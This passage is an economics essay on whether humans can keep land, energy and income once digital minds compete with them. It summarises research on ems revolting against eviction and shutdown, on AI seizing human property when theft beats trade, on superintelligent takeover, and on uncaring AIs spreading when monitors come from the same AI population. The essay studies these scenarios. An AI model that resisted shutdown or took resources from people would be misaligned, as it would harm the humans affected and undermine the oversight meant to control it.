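In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that human labour would lose its importance, just as horse labour had. Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, answer that humans, unlike horses, can own capital, vote and revolt, and that people want some services only from other people. Leontief had noted the political difference himself, joking that horses with a vote might have got the money they needed from Congress (quoted in *Jobs threatened by machines*, 2016). *You are not a horse* adds that horses had no other kind of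 work to move into.

For land, the most important difference between humans and horses is probably ownership. The farmer owned both the horse and the field, so he kept the whole gain from growing something else there instead of horse feed. A human who owns her field can refuse to sell it for a data centre, or sell it for far more than her food costs. A human who rents is closer to the horse's position, although she can vote.

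### A fifth of a hectare

The world has about 1.6 billion hectares of cropland and 8 billion people, or 0.2 hectares per person. If sunlight averages 200 watts per square metre over day and night, and solar panels convert a fifth of it, covering one person's 2,000 square metres with panels would yield 80 kilowatts. That could power 100 AI chips such as the H100, at 800 watts each.

This estimate is generous. If each card uses a kilowatt, as assumed above, the plot would power only 80 cards, and the gaps between rows of panels on a real solar farm could cut the power by three quarters.

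To compare bids for the plot, suppose the human and each digital mind produce $30 worth of work an hour. The human works 2,000 hours a year and spends $20,000 on necessities other than food. The minds work all 8,760 hours in a year, and each accelerator costs $2 an hour, including its share of the panels and upkeep.

| Who uses the plot | Number it supports | Output per year | Other costs per year | Highest affordable rent per year |
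|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | $60,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Minds needing 1 accelerator each | 100 | $26.3 million | $1.75 million | $24.5 million |
| Minds needing 10 each | 10 | $2.63 million | $1.75 million | $876,000 |
| Minds needing 1,000 each | 0.1 | $26,000 | $1.75 million | None |

These cases correspond to 10^15, 10^16 and 10^18 operations per second, the range in the earlier running-cost table. At the low end, the minds can pay about 600 times as much as the human. At the high end, a single mind would need ten plots and would lose money even if the land were free. The ranking would be the same with a quarter as many accelerators on the plot.

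The result depends just as much on the value of what each mind produces. If a mind that needs 1,000 accelerators did scientific work worth $2,100 an hour, it could pay $87,600 for the plot and outbid the human. If the price of everyone's work fell to $3 an hour, minds needing ten accelerators would lose money, but minds needing one could still pay $876,000. The human would earn $6,000, which would not cover her other necessities, let alone the land.

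Any digital mind that makes more than 4.6 cents of profit per accelerator-hour could outbid a human who can pay $40,000 for the plot, and almost any digital mind that can support itself would make that much. But digital minds would need very little land at first. The 7 million digital workers that Epoch AI estimated OpenAI could run would need about 14,000 hectares at one accelerator each, less than a hundred-thousandth of the world's cropland. Using all that cropland would take 800 billion accelerators. Solar panels also work in deserts, where they don't displace crops. Digital minds could outbid farmers, but farmland is safe for now because chips are scarce and other land is available.

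The human ranks first, however, when value is compared per unit of energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so she produces $68 for each kilowatt-hour of food she eats. A digital mind that needs one accelerator produces $37.50 per kilowatt-hour, and one that needs ten produces $3.75. The human loses the competition for the plot of land because crops capture so little of the sunlight that falls on them. If factories could turn electricity into food at 5% efficiency, the plot's 80 kilowatts would feed 40 people.

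However, people also use energy for heating, transport and manufactured goods. If all of this comes to 5 kilowatts per person, the human produces only $1.37 per kilowatt-hour, less than the mind that needs ten accelerators does.

### One shared limit or two separate ones

Ecologists have a rule that when two species depend on the same scarce resource, the one that can maintain its numbers at a lower level of the resource displaces the other. The level at which a species' numbers hold steady is called its R*. Suppose one alga has an R* of 2 micrograms of phosphate per litre of water and another has an R* of 5. In water with 10 micrograms, both multiply and use up phosphate. When the level falls to 5, the second alga stops increasing, but the first continues and drives the level down towards 2, so the second dies out.

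*A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence* gives the general rule that the species with the lowest R* (the minimum resource level at which its population can persist) outcompetes all the others. The rule comes from a theory by the ecologist David Tilman. *Ecology and evolution of competitive trait variation in natural phytoplankton communities* reports that about 75% of the tests in a meta-analysis supported the theory's predictions.

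In the earlier example of an economy with a fixed amount of land, the wage corresponds to phosphate. Digital minds multiply until the wage falls to $3, and humans need $5. For land, the equivalent of a low R* is being able to survive when rents are high. Needing more of a resource doesn't necessarily put a population at a disadvantage, since a digital mind that uses 50 times as much power as a human can still outcompete humans if it earns enough to pay for that power.

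Zhang and Becks (2025), in *Mechanistic prediction of community composition across resource conditions and species richness*, give two conditions for two species to coexist. Different resources must limit them, and each species must use more of the resource that limits it most. Chips and food seem to meet both conditions. A shortage of chips would stop digital minds from multiplying, a shortage of food would limit humans, and digital minds don't use food. This is similar to Smith's argument that a compute shortage protects human jobs.

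But chip factories can expand. If they make so many chips that electricity becomes the limit, digital minds and humans will again depend on the same resource, because growing and transporting food also takes energy. If the electricity comes from solar panels on farmland, digital minds will be using up farmland, the resource that limits humans.

Zhang and Becks's results suggest that coexistence isn't guaranteed even with two limits. They grew 12 species of green algae separately to measure what each one needed and consumed, then used the measurements to predict the make-up of 960 mixed cultures with 83% accuracy. Of the 66 pairs of species competing for nitrate and phosphorus, 20 met the first condition and only eight (12%) met both. Many pairs failed because a species tends to consume less of whichever essential nutrient limits its growth. Humans and digital minds don't share that problem,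 so the 12% figure is not an estimate of their chances of coexisting.

Unlike the algae, AI depends on its competitor. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao 2026), AI systems that share the same software and hardware can all fail at once, and humans help to restore them. If AI can't recover without this help, a shrinking human population weakens AI too, so AI never drives humans to extinction. Once AI can recover alone, humans lose that protection, and a decline in their numbers can cause further decline, because fewer humans have less help to offer and AI gains less by benefiting them. These results rely on the assumption that AI harms humans whenever it acts only for itself, which may be too pessimistic for AI that has to buy what it uses.

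### Whether cheap goods make land expensive

Digital minds could raise the price of land without using any. If they make legal advice, films and clothes almost free, people may spend the savings competing for homes in good locations. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, works out when this would happen in an economy with automated goods, a fixed supply of land, and a third good that stands for everything else. If everyone divides their spending between land and the third good in the same proportion, then:

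total land rent = *k* × (*M* − spending on automated goods)

*M* is the value of everything people own apart from land, and *k* is what they spend on land for each dollar they spend on the third good. Suppose *M* is $100, *k* is 1 and people spend $40 on automated goods, so land rent is $60. If automated goods then become 90% cheaper and people buy five times as many, they spend $20 on them, and land rent rises to $80. If they instead buy 20 times as many, they spend $80, and land rent falls to $20. Cheap AI therefore raises land rents only if people spend less in total on automated goods.

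Song applies similar reasoning to the rent on compute. If the number of chips and the demand for output stay fixed while each chip does more and more work, the rent disappears. If the chips can't produce as much as people want, the rent can last. In simulations with invented numbers, rent fell from 64 to almost zero in the first case and rose from 446 to 607 in the second. The second case fits the high chip rents of 2026.

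The model leaves out the most direct form of competition, in which data centres bid against households for land and electricity, because its automated goods require neither. Including those bids would push land rents higher than the formula predicts.

### Whether there is enough for everyone

Some people who want faster AI development argue that superintelligences, AIs far more capable than any human, would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky accepts that they would give up little energy by sparing Earth, which receives only 4.5 × 10^−10 of the Sun's light. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77.

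But Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who would like it, because people have no reason to spend even a tiny share of their wealth on something they don't care about. Similarly, if a superintelligence surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for Earth would give it slightly less energy for everything else it wanted. Humans couldn't simply buy the sunlight back, either. They would have to offer something the superintelligence couldn't get elsewhere for less energy, just as Arnault wouldn't pay $77 for a biscuit he could buy for less.

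The argument depends on some AI wanting nearly all the sunlight, not just a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky thinks developers will keep building more ambitious AI because it solves harder problems and earns more money. Some people stop working after their first million dollars, but others still become billionaires. So it is plausible that at least one AI would keep wanting more energy, even if others didn't. Whether it could take nearly all the sunlight would depend on whether other AIs and humans could stop it.

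One reply is that a superintelligence would need only slight concern for humans to spare them. A billionth of the Sun's output is more than twice the sunlight that reaches Earth, and Yudkowsky calculates that 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of that sunlight, would keep 8 billion human bodies running. But he argues that humans would then survive almost entirely because of the concern, and very little because of the size of the solar system. He doesn't expect developers to succeed in creating that concern. Random generosity wouldn't help much either. Arnault could afford about 2 billion gifts of $77, but there are far more possible things to spend $77 on.

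The history of horses gives some support to the reply. Olmstead and Rhode note that the United States had 5.3 million horses in January 1999, almost all kept for recreation. People's fondness for horses kept millions of them alive after they were no longer needed for work. But there were only about a fifth as many as in 1918, and their owners decided how they lived.

Slight concern for humans may also not be enough while digital minds are confined to Earth. Cropland covers about a tenth of the planet's land, so leaving it to humans would be a much larger sacrifice than giving up 4.5 × 10^−10 of the Sun's light. Digital minds would have to care about humans a good deal more to make that sacrifice, unless the law required it or they had enough desert to build on.

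### More welfare from the same resources

Digital minds might also have a moral claim to land and energy. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that digital minds could get far more welfare than humans from the same resources. They might need fewer resources to stay alive, experience more in each calendar year because they run faster, or feel more intense pleasure. If the energy that supports one human for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, it would provide 120 times as much life.

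Today's hardware falls far short of that. If a person uses 5 kilowatts in total, a digital mind would have to run on about 42 watts, a twentieth of what one accelerator uses. The argument also requires digital minds to be conscious or to matter morally for some other reason, and a mind that is good at drafting contracts might not meet that condition.

If digital minds do matter morally, ordinary principles of fairness could work against humans. Shulman and Bostrom consider a basic income paid equally to everyone, including digital minds. As digital minds multiplied, the payment would have to fall below what a human needs to survive. Dividing the money according to who benefits most would be even worse for humans, since the money needed to keep a human alive for one more day might support a digital mind for a year. Digital minds with equal votes could also outvote humans on taxes and property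 rights.

Many moral views don't require people to give what they own to whoever would benefit most from it. Shulman and Bostrom also suggest that society could limit copying, just as it would probably limit human births if anyone could have a baby every few minutes. Shared voting rights for copies could stop people from winning elections by copying themselves.

Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise that gives 99.99% of resources to digital minds and 0.01% to humans. Someone who cares only about total welfare would consider this about 99.99% as good as giving digital minds everything. Ordinary humans might consider it at least 90% as good as having everything themselves, because the economy would be so much larger. Even 0.01% of the Sun's output is about 220,000 times the sunlight that reaches Earth. Shulman and Bostrom think the harder problem is making such a deal last once digital minds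 vastly outnumber the humans it protects.

### Limits on data centres

Smith thinks the real economic danger of AI is that it could take too much land and energy, rather than all the jobs. He favours laws to prevent this, though perhaps not the hard cap on data centres that Senator Bernie Sanders wants.

Limiting the power data centres use would protect humans' electricity supply better than their wages. Suppose governments capped the world's data centres at a combined 100 gigawatts, enough for 125 million accelerators at 800 watts each. These could run 125 million minds needing one accelerator each, or 125,000 minds needing 1,000 each. If better software halved the compute each mind needed, the number of minds competing with humans for work would double without using any more power.

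Reserving farmland for crops would prevent solar farms from pushing up food prices by taking over fields, but data centres could still expand in deserts or buy power from the grid.

A tax on electricity would fall most heavily on minds that need a lot of compute. At $1 per kilowatt-hour, it would add 80 cents an hour to the cost of a mind that needs one accelerator, and $8 for one that needs ten. In the earlier example, the first would still make a large profit and could keep multiplying, while the second's profit would fall from $10 an hour to $2.

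A worldwide cap would also give compute a lasting scarcity rent, as in Song's second case. Suppose an accelerator costs $2 an hour to run, and the cap keeps its rental price at $5. A permit to run one would then be worth $3 an hour, and permits for all 125 million accelerators would be worth about $3.3 trillion a year. If governments gave the permits to existing data centres, the centres' owners would receive this money. If governments auctioned the permits, they could pay every person on Earth about $410 a year. Either way, society would lose the work that additional accelerators could have done.

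## Whether humans could live on what they own

If wages fall below what humans need to survive, people could still live on dividends, interest and rent. Someone who needs $10,000 a year (2,000 hours of work at the $5 an hour used in earlier examples) could get it from $200,000 of assets that return 5%. In 1994 Hanson argued that most people could end up richer this way than they had been while working.

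### Richer without wages

Hanson counts wealth as the market value of everything that produces income, including land, company shares and people's ability to work. Cheap uploads would make a human's ability to work less valuable, but he expects total wealth to rise. People who owned a bit of everything, including shares in the firms that lend to uploads, would then gain more from their investments than they lost in wages.

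Suppose a household's future wages are worth $600,000 today and it owns $200,000 of shares. If its wages fall by 90%, it loses $540,000, so its shares have to grow to 3.7 times their current value to make up for the loss. If the household owned only $20,000 of shares, they would have to grow to 28 times their current value.

Many households are closer to the second case. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) reports United States Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything).

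Because most people's main asset is their labour, Hanson suggested letting them sell a fraction of their future wages in return for shares in mutual funds, so that a young lawyer could own part of the upload economy before her pay collapsed. He advised anyone who couldn't diversify to save more. He also worried that people would fail to diversify and then demand that politicians fix their mistake. He preferred a tax on copies to a ban, but the tax would help only if governments could work out who had lost, and he admitted that they have often failed at this.

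Hanson's argument also depends on investors receiving a large share of what uploads earn. He thought this would happen if uploads competed hard for loans and the law let lenders enforce repayment.

Bryan Caplan restated the argument on Econlib (2011) after a conversation with Hanson. In his version, wages fall to subsistence for both humans and robots, but humans also own land, capital and vast numbers of robots, while the robots have only their wages. He summarized this as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", referring to Julian Simon, who thought population growth makes people richer, and Thomas Malthus, who thought it keeps them poor.

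One of Caplan's readers noted that wages would probably fall to what robots need, which is less than humans need, so people without land or capital would be in trouble. Another expected land rents to rise so far that only people who already owned enough land for food and a home would be safe.

A third reader argued that the human population too could grow faster than its wealth, if artificial wombs let people have far more children. Even ordinary births could have this effect. Hanson mentions the Hutterites, a religious group in the United States that has averaged nine children per family for a century. If every couple had nine children, each generation would be 4.5 times as large as the last. With 30-year generations, a family's wealth would have to grow by 5.1% a year to keep each member as rich as before.

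### Getting richer while owning less

Suppose humans start with all the world's wealth. Their wealth then grows by 3% a year, while total wealth, including what digital minds own, grows by 30%.

| Years | Human wealth (start = 1) | Total wealth (start = 1) | Humans' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 1.34 | 13.8 | 9.7% |
| 20 | 1.81 | 190 | 0.95% |
| 30 | 2.43 | 2,620 | 0.09% |

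After ten years humans are a third richer and own about a tenth of everything.

Humans could fall behind like this even if their investments did as well as anyone else's. If capital returns 35% a year and humans spend 32% of their wealth each year, their wealth grows by 3% a year, while that of an owner who spends only 5% grows by 30%. Patel, summarising his essay with Trammell, expects the descendants of the most patient and sophisticated of today's AI investors to end up controlling all the galaxies.

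For most purposes, the amount of wealth humans own matters more than their share of the total. A person who can afford food, medicine and a home does not go hungry because someone else owns a thousand times as much. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson makes an exception for things that many people want and nobody can make more of, such as land with a sea view. He notes that this problem shrinks if the richer group wants different things, for example if digital minds prefer land in the mountains.

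Suppose a human tenant has $40,000 a year from investments and pays $10,000 in rent. If her income grows with human wealth and rents grow with total wealth, then after ten years her income is about $54,000 a year and her rent is $138,000. A human who owns her home avoids this problem unless her property tax rises with the value of her land.

Humans' share of total wealth also matters in any contest where the bigger spender tends to win, such as lobbying or war. If humans and digital minds each spend 5% of their wealth on defence, digital minds spend nine times as much as humans after ten years and about 100 times as much after twenty.

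Hanson thought that modest savings and secure property rights could support many descendants. At a 5% return, $17,400 set aside today would grow to $200,000 in 50 years, enough to pay $10,000 a year. But this works only if digital minds, or whoever controls them, don't take the money.

### Eviction

Carl Shulman doubted that they would. In *“Evicting” brain emulations* (2008), he accepts Hanson's prediction that copying pushes wages down to roughly the cost of running an em, and then asks what happens when a better em is developed.

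In Shulman's example, one of Google's server farms runs millions of copies of a programmer called Alice, all experts in the same programming language. A new language replaces it, and copies of Bob, who knows the new one, offer to do the work for less. If the Alices can afford $3 an hour for hardware and the Bobs can afford $3.15, Google can raise the rent above $3, and it shuts down the Alices when they can't pay.

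The Alices can't keep their jobs by learning the new language, because they earn too little to take thousands of hours off work. Training every copy separately would also be wasteful when an investor can train one and copy it. The workers with new skills therefore tend to be new copies, which replace the old ones each time the market changes.

Most of the population would then be poor and would expect to die when something better replaced them. Shulman asks whether millions of Alices, who know each other well and have nothing to lose, would accept this without resisting. They might use politics or violence to take enough capital to stay alive, and other ems facing the same fate might join them. Ems would also outnumber humans and do most of the work, possibly including military work. Shulman concludes that the owners would probably lose their property unless they had a reliable way to make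 ems obey. But anyone with that much control could also use ems to take over the world.

The argument is weaker if ems don't mind being shut down. Hanson suggested in 1994 that copying would favour minds that regard eviction as little worse than forgetting a party because they were drunk, since such minds would take more chances on new copies. Shulman's later paper, *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes evolutionary pressures towards groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. That wouldn't necessarily protect human owners, because an em willing to die for its group might be an especially dangerous tenant.

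### Why the Alices might not revolt

Hanson replied to fears of an upload revolt by asking why short people don't kill all the tall people tonight. Many groups could seize power if their members coordinated, but they rarely try. Short people have tall friends, and they know that if they killed the tall people, blond people might be next. Similarly, grown children don't refuse to repay their student loans or stop paying for their parents' pensions.

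He found violence more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, or slaves and their owners. He therefore recommended letting uploads live and work among humans, and lend and trade through the same institutions. He advised against treating uploads as property or taxing them especially heavily. This limits his proposal to compensate humans by taxing copies, because a tax large enough to support everyone might give uploads a reason to revolt.

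In *Retiring Humans*, Hanson compares humanity after the arrival of ems to retired people. He says that the young have economic reasons, not just empathy, for not killing pensioners and taking their savings, and that many people overlook these reasons. A reader objected that robots could easily coordinate against humans because everyone can tell humans from robots. The comparison also leaves out that most young people have a personal interest in protecting pensioners because they expect to be old one day, whereas digital minds will never become biological humans.

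Caplan expected peace for a different reason, which was that humans would at first choose which brains to copy, and employers would choose docile ones. He compared the resulting ems to farm animals, which humans have bred for docility and which don't organise rebellions. He expected humans to be rich and safe, and most ems to be effectively slaves. This didn't trouble him, because he doubted ems would be conscious.

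Caplan was much more worried about ems that resemble ordinary people. In an assessment of *The Age of Em* on Econlib (2016), he argued that a small risk of conflict in each generation of ems adds up quickly, because ems live through many generations during one human lifetime. If they run at 1,000 times human speed, 1,000 of their generations pass during one of ours, and a 0.1% risk per em generation becomes a 63% chance of at least one conflict. He also expected ems to develop a separate identity within a few of their own generations, which would remove the friendships that Hanson relied on.

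High speed also makes docile ems harder to supervise. One of Caplan's readers pointed out that years could pass for a fast em between a human owner's daily checks (2.7 years at 1,000 times human speed). Top managers might run even faster and do millennia of work between checks. The reader expected that companies giving such managers more freedom would outcompete companies that kept humans in charge. Docility therefore seems to protect the first human owners better than it protects later ones.

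### When taking beats trading

A digital mind might profit from taking human property even if it never faces eviction. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* illustrates this with a human and an AI that both make hamburgers and cat videos.

| Producer | Energy per hamburger | Energy per cat video |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 10,000 joules | 10,000 joules |
| AI | 5 joules | 20 joules |

If the human makes a video and trades it to the AI for two hamburgers, both gain. The human gets two hamburgers for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20. But the AI could make 500 videos with the 10,000 joules the human spent on one, so it would gain far more by taking that energy than the 10 joules it saves by trading.

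Ricardo's argument assumes that the human can keep the energy. The article concludes that comparative advantage makes trade worthwhile for an AI if humans already have some protection against theft, but does not itself provide that protection.

The article adds that if the human makes 100 videos a day and the world lasts one day, the AI would attempt a theft even with a one in 50,000 chance of success. This exaggerates the temptation, because the AI could make 50,000 videos with the human's energy for the day, so an attempt at those odds would gain it only one video on average. If attempting the theft ended trade for the day, the AI would lose the 1,000 joules it saves by trading, and the attempt would be worthwhile only if its chance of success were better than one in 1,000. If the AI also lost a million joules to fines or damage when it failed, it would need slightly better than even odds.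 Punishment can therefore protect humans even from a much more productive AI, if someone can impose it.

Rich countries don't usually invade poorer ones, but the article argues that this offers little comfort. Much of a country's value is in its people and infrastructure, which an invasion would damage. Voters may also object, and no country is 500 times better than another at everything.

### Three reasons for restraint

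Punishment may be impossible if the AI is strong enough. The economist Henry Thompson, in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), gives three reasons why even then a superintelligence that cares nothing for humans might not take everything.

Thompson's example is an AI that wants zinc, which humans own. Suppose humans mine 100 tonnes a year. If the AI takes it all, people stop bothering to mine much, and it gets only 20 tonnes in each later year. If it takes 60 tonnes and leaves the rest, people keep mining and it gets 60 every year. It will hold back if:

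*d* × (*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

*S* is what it gets in the first year if it takes everything (100), *s* is what it then gets in each later year (20), and *T* is what it gets each year if it holds back (60). *d* is how much it values a tonne next year compared with a tonne now. With these numbers, *d* has to be at least 0.5.

If rival AIs control other areas, an AI has a reason to limit what it takes, because people can move their mining to an area where the local AI takes less. A single dominant AI has a different reason, which Thompson borrows from the economist Mancur Olson's work on dictators. It can expect to collect from humans for a long time, so it loses if taking too much leaves them no reason to work. The formula is the same in both cases.

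The third reason applies to an AI that has only one chance to take anything. The AI can't steal zinc that nobody has mined, so humans can mine just enough for themselves and refuse to produce more unless it pays in advance. If buying zinc is worth 50 to the AI and its next-best option is worth 30, it will pay in advance as long as it values later delivery at least 60% as much as immediate delivery.

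Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it can keep backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. He warns that designing AI to care only about the short term, which some researchers suggest for safety, could make a powerful AI more likely to take everything at once. An AI that might lose control to a rival would also be impatient. If it expected a 60% chance of losing its territory within a year, *d* would be at most 0.4, and it would take all the zinc.

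Thompson's reasons apply to people whose work the AI wants, and he argues that comparative advantage would keep human work valuable to it. If the AI could instead seize the mine, run it with robots and get 120 tonnes a year, *s* would be larger than *S*, and the AI would not leave the mine to humans however patient it was. People who live on rents and dividends while machines do the work are in a similar position, because the AI loses little if they stop being productive. Thompson also accepts that his argument allows slavery. A patient AI would feed and educate its slaves if that made them produce more.

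### When AI no longer needs humans

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, studies what happens as AI's need for human work disappears. Humans and AI bargain over a fixed stock of resources. If the AI cares nothing for humans, an agreement can leave humans better off than they were before AI only if:

share of resources humans need < AI's dependence on humans + cost humans can impose on AI

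Humans need a share that makes them as well off as they were before AI. AI's dependence on humans is the fraction of its output that it would lose without their help, and the loss humans can impose on AI is also a fraction of that output.

In Mohseni's example of how resources affect human welfare, humans need 5% of resources if AI makes those resources 20 times as productive in human hands. A good agreement is possible if AI would lose 10% of its output without humans. If it would lose only 3%, humans also need to be able to cause a further loss of more than 2%, for example by damaging data centres.

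Mohseni assumes that as AI becomes more capable, it depends less on humans, and any damage humans can do becomes small compared with what AI produces. If this dependence and relative damage both fall to zero, humans stay as well off as before only if AI cares about them. If AI also always has a use for more resources, the care required approaches complete devotion to human interests.

Humans can do badly even while AI still needs them, because bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed. An AI with a strong bargaining position could pay people just enough to keep them working. Competition between humans makes this worse, because groups that can supply the same input undercut each other until none gains from the deal. A small group that controls something AI can't get elsewhere, such as chips, can do much better, but everyone else then depends on its goodwill.

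The condition is easier to meet if humans need only a small share of resources. If AI makes resources 1,000 times as productive, that share is only 0.1%, and a small threat might be enough. Hanson's argument about short people suggests one possible threat. If many AIs hold property under the same laws as humans, an AI that seizes human land makes its own property less safe, and that loss could easily exceed 0.1% of its output. Mohseni's model treats AI as a single party in most results, so it includes this effect only as part of the losses from conflict.

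Mohseni gives two replies. The first is that humans will always need some land, food and energy, which limits how far technology can reduce the share they need. The second is that somebody has to enforce the law, and if the enforcer is an AI, humans depend on what that AI cares about.

Care for humans may also be hard to preserve when many versions of an AI compete. In another of Mohseni's results, AIs multiply in proportion to the resources they keep. Suppose caring AIs leave 5% to humans and uncaring ones leave nothing. If monitors catch 20% of the uncaring AIs and confiscate 20% of what each one owns, the average penalty is 4%, so the uncaring AIs spread. If monitors confiscate 30%, the average penalty is 6% and the uncaring AIs die out. But if the monitors come from the same population of AIs, this works only while less than about 17% of that population is uncaring. Above that, the monitors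 miss too much and the uncaring AIs take over.

### Owners who can't tell what their machines are doing

Owners could lose their income even if nobody steals anything. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy where humans own all the firms and electricity and can unplug any machine. Each machine makes new machines first and then consumer goods. It copies its software onto every machine it makes, and that software determines how many machines to make before switching to consumer goods.

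In the best outcome for humans, each machine builds one replacement for itself and otherwise makes consumer goods. If a copying error produces a machine that makes an average of 1.01 machines instead of one, and its descendants do the same, there will be about 2.7 of them after 100 generations and about 21,000 after 1,000.

If buyers can see exactly how each machine's software behaves, the market can solve this problem. The price of machines that over-reproduce can fall until firms no longer earn enough from making them to cover the electricity, and the number of these machines then stops growing.

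But Ely and Szentes prove that this fails if buyers have even slightly imperfect information. A machine with a tiny error has a small advantage in reproduction, and it is so hard to tell from a sound machine that the price penalty is much smaller than the advantage. The faulty machines spread, and later errors push further in the same direction. In the only stable outcome, machines make only more machines, and humans have nothing to consume. If buyers have no information, the prices of machines and electricity are zero in that outcome, so owning all of them brings in no income.

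The result depends on machines copying their own software and on humans being unable to change it. Owners who installed the software on every new machine from one carefully checked master copy could stop small errors from building up. That would be easy for today's AI models, since developers already run many copies from one set of weights. It would be harder if AI systems designed and trained their successors, because each generation would have new software to check. The model doesn't predict how many years the collapse would take. Its main lesson for owners is that a legal claim to a machine's output is worth little if they can't check that output.

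### Sharing the income

Even if humans avoid all this and keep secure control of their property, most people would still own too little to live on, so they would need a share of what others own.

Growiec and colleagues expect nearly all income to eventually go to the owners of physical capital, including chips and robots. AI software can run on whatever hardware exists, so hardware becomes the scarce input. They also expect a tax on the tokens that AI developers sell to become irrelevant as software's share of income shrinks, though at first it would raise money from a very small group of owners. A tax on chips, robots and other capital would keep raising money.

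A *universal basic income* pays everyone the same regular amount. No country has introduced one permanently. The payment has to grow with the economy, or it soon becomes trivial. A fixed payment that starts at 20% of average income is worth only 1.5% of average income after ten years of 30% annual growth. If taxes on capital fund the payments, owners can move their assets to countries with lower taxes, so Growiec and colleagues think a basic income would probably require international cooperation. The owners would also keep their capital, which would give them the motive and the money to lobby for smaller payments.

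*Universal basic capital* gives everyone a right to a share of capital income. One version would require large companies to transfer part of their stock to a public fund that everyone owns equally. A government could base each company's contribution on its domestic sales to discourage companies from moving abroad. Payments would rise automatically as capital grows. But people would have to be barred from selling their shares, because otherwise the poorest might sell first and ownership would become concentrated again.

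A fund also has to reinvest enough to keep its share of the world's capital. Suppose that capital is worth $100,000 per person and grows by 30% a year, and a fund owns 20% of it, or $20,000 per person. If capital returns 35% a year, the fund could pay out 5% of its value each year and reinvest the rest of its returns. Each person would get $1,000 in the first year, and annual payments would pass $10,000 after about nine years. If the fund instead paid out all its returns, each person would get $7,000 a year, but the payment would never grow, and after ten years the fund would own only 1.5% of the world's capital. With the smaller payout, taxes would have to supplement the payments in the early years, because few people could live on $1,000 a year.

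Trammell and Patel argue that a progressive worldwide tax on capital is "essentially the only way" to prevent extreme inequality (quoted in Albrecht). Without worldwide cooperation, a country that owns few chips or AI companies could tax only the capital within its reach. Growiec and colleagues point out that it makes no difference to that country's citizens whether the remaining gains go to foreigners or to AI systems that control their own money.

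All these plans assume that AI obeys human governments. Growiec and colleagues say that their proposals would be irrelevant if AI took control of the world's capital. They also describe a milder outcome in which AI respects human property but builds up its own. Humans' share of the economy would then shrink towards zero, as would the share that their governments could tax without AI's consent.

Mohseni recommends committing AI to future terms while humans can still stop the move to more independent AI, since AI would have more bargaining power later. This is also a reason to set up a public fund early. AI companies currently need governments for building permits, grid connections and courts, so a government could demand shares in return. A government would have less to offer a self-sufficient AI economy that already owned most of the world's capital.
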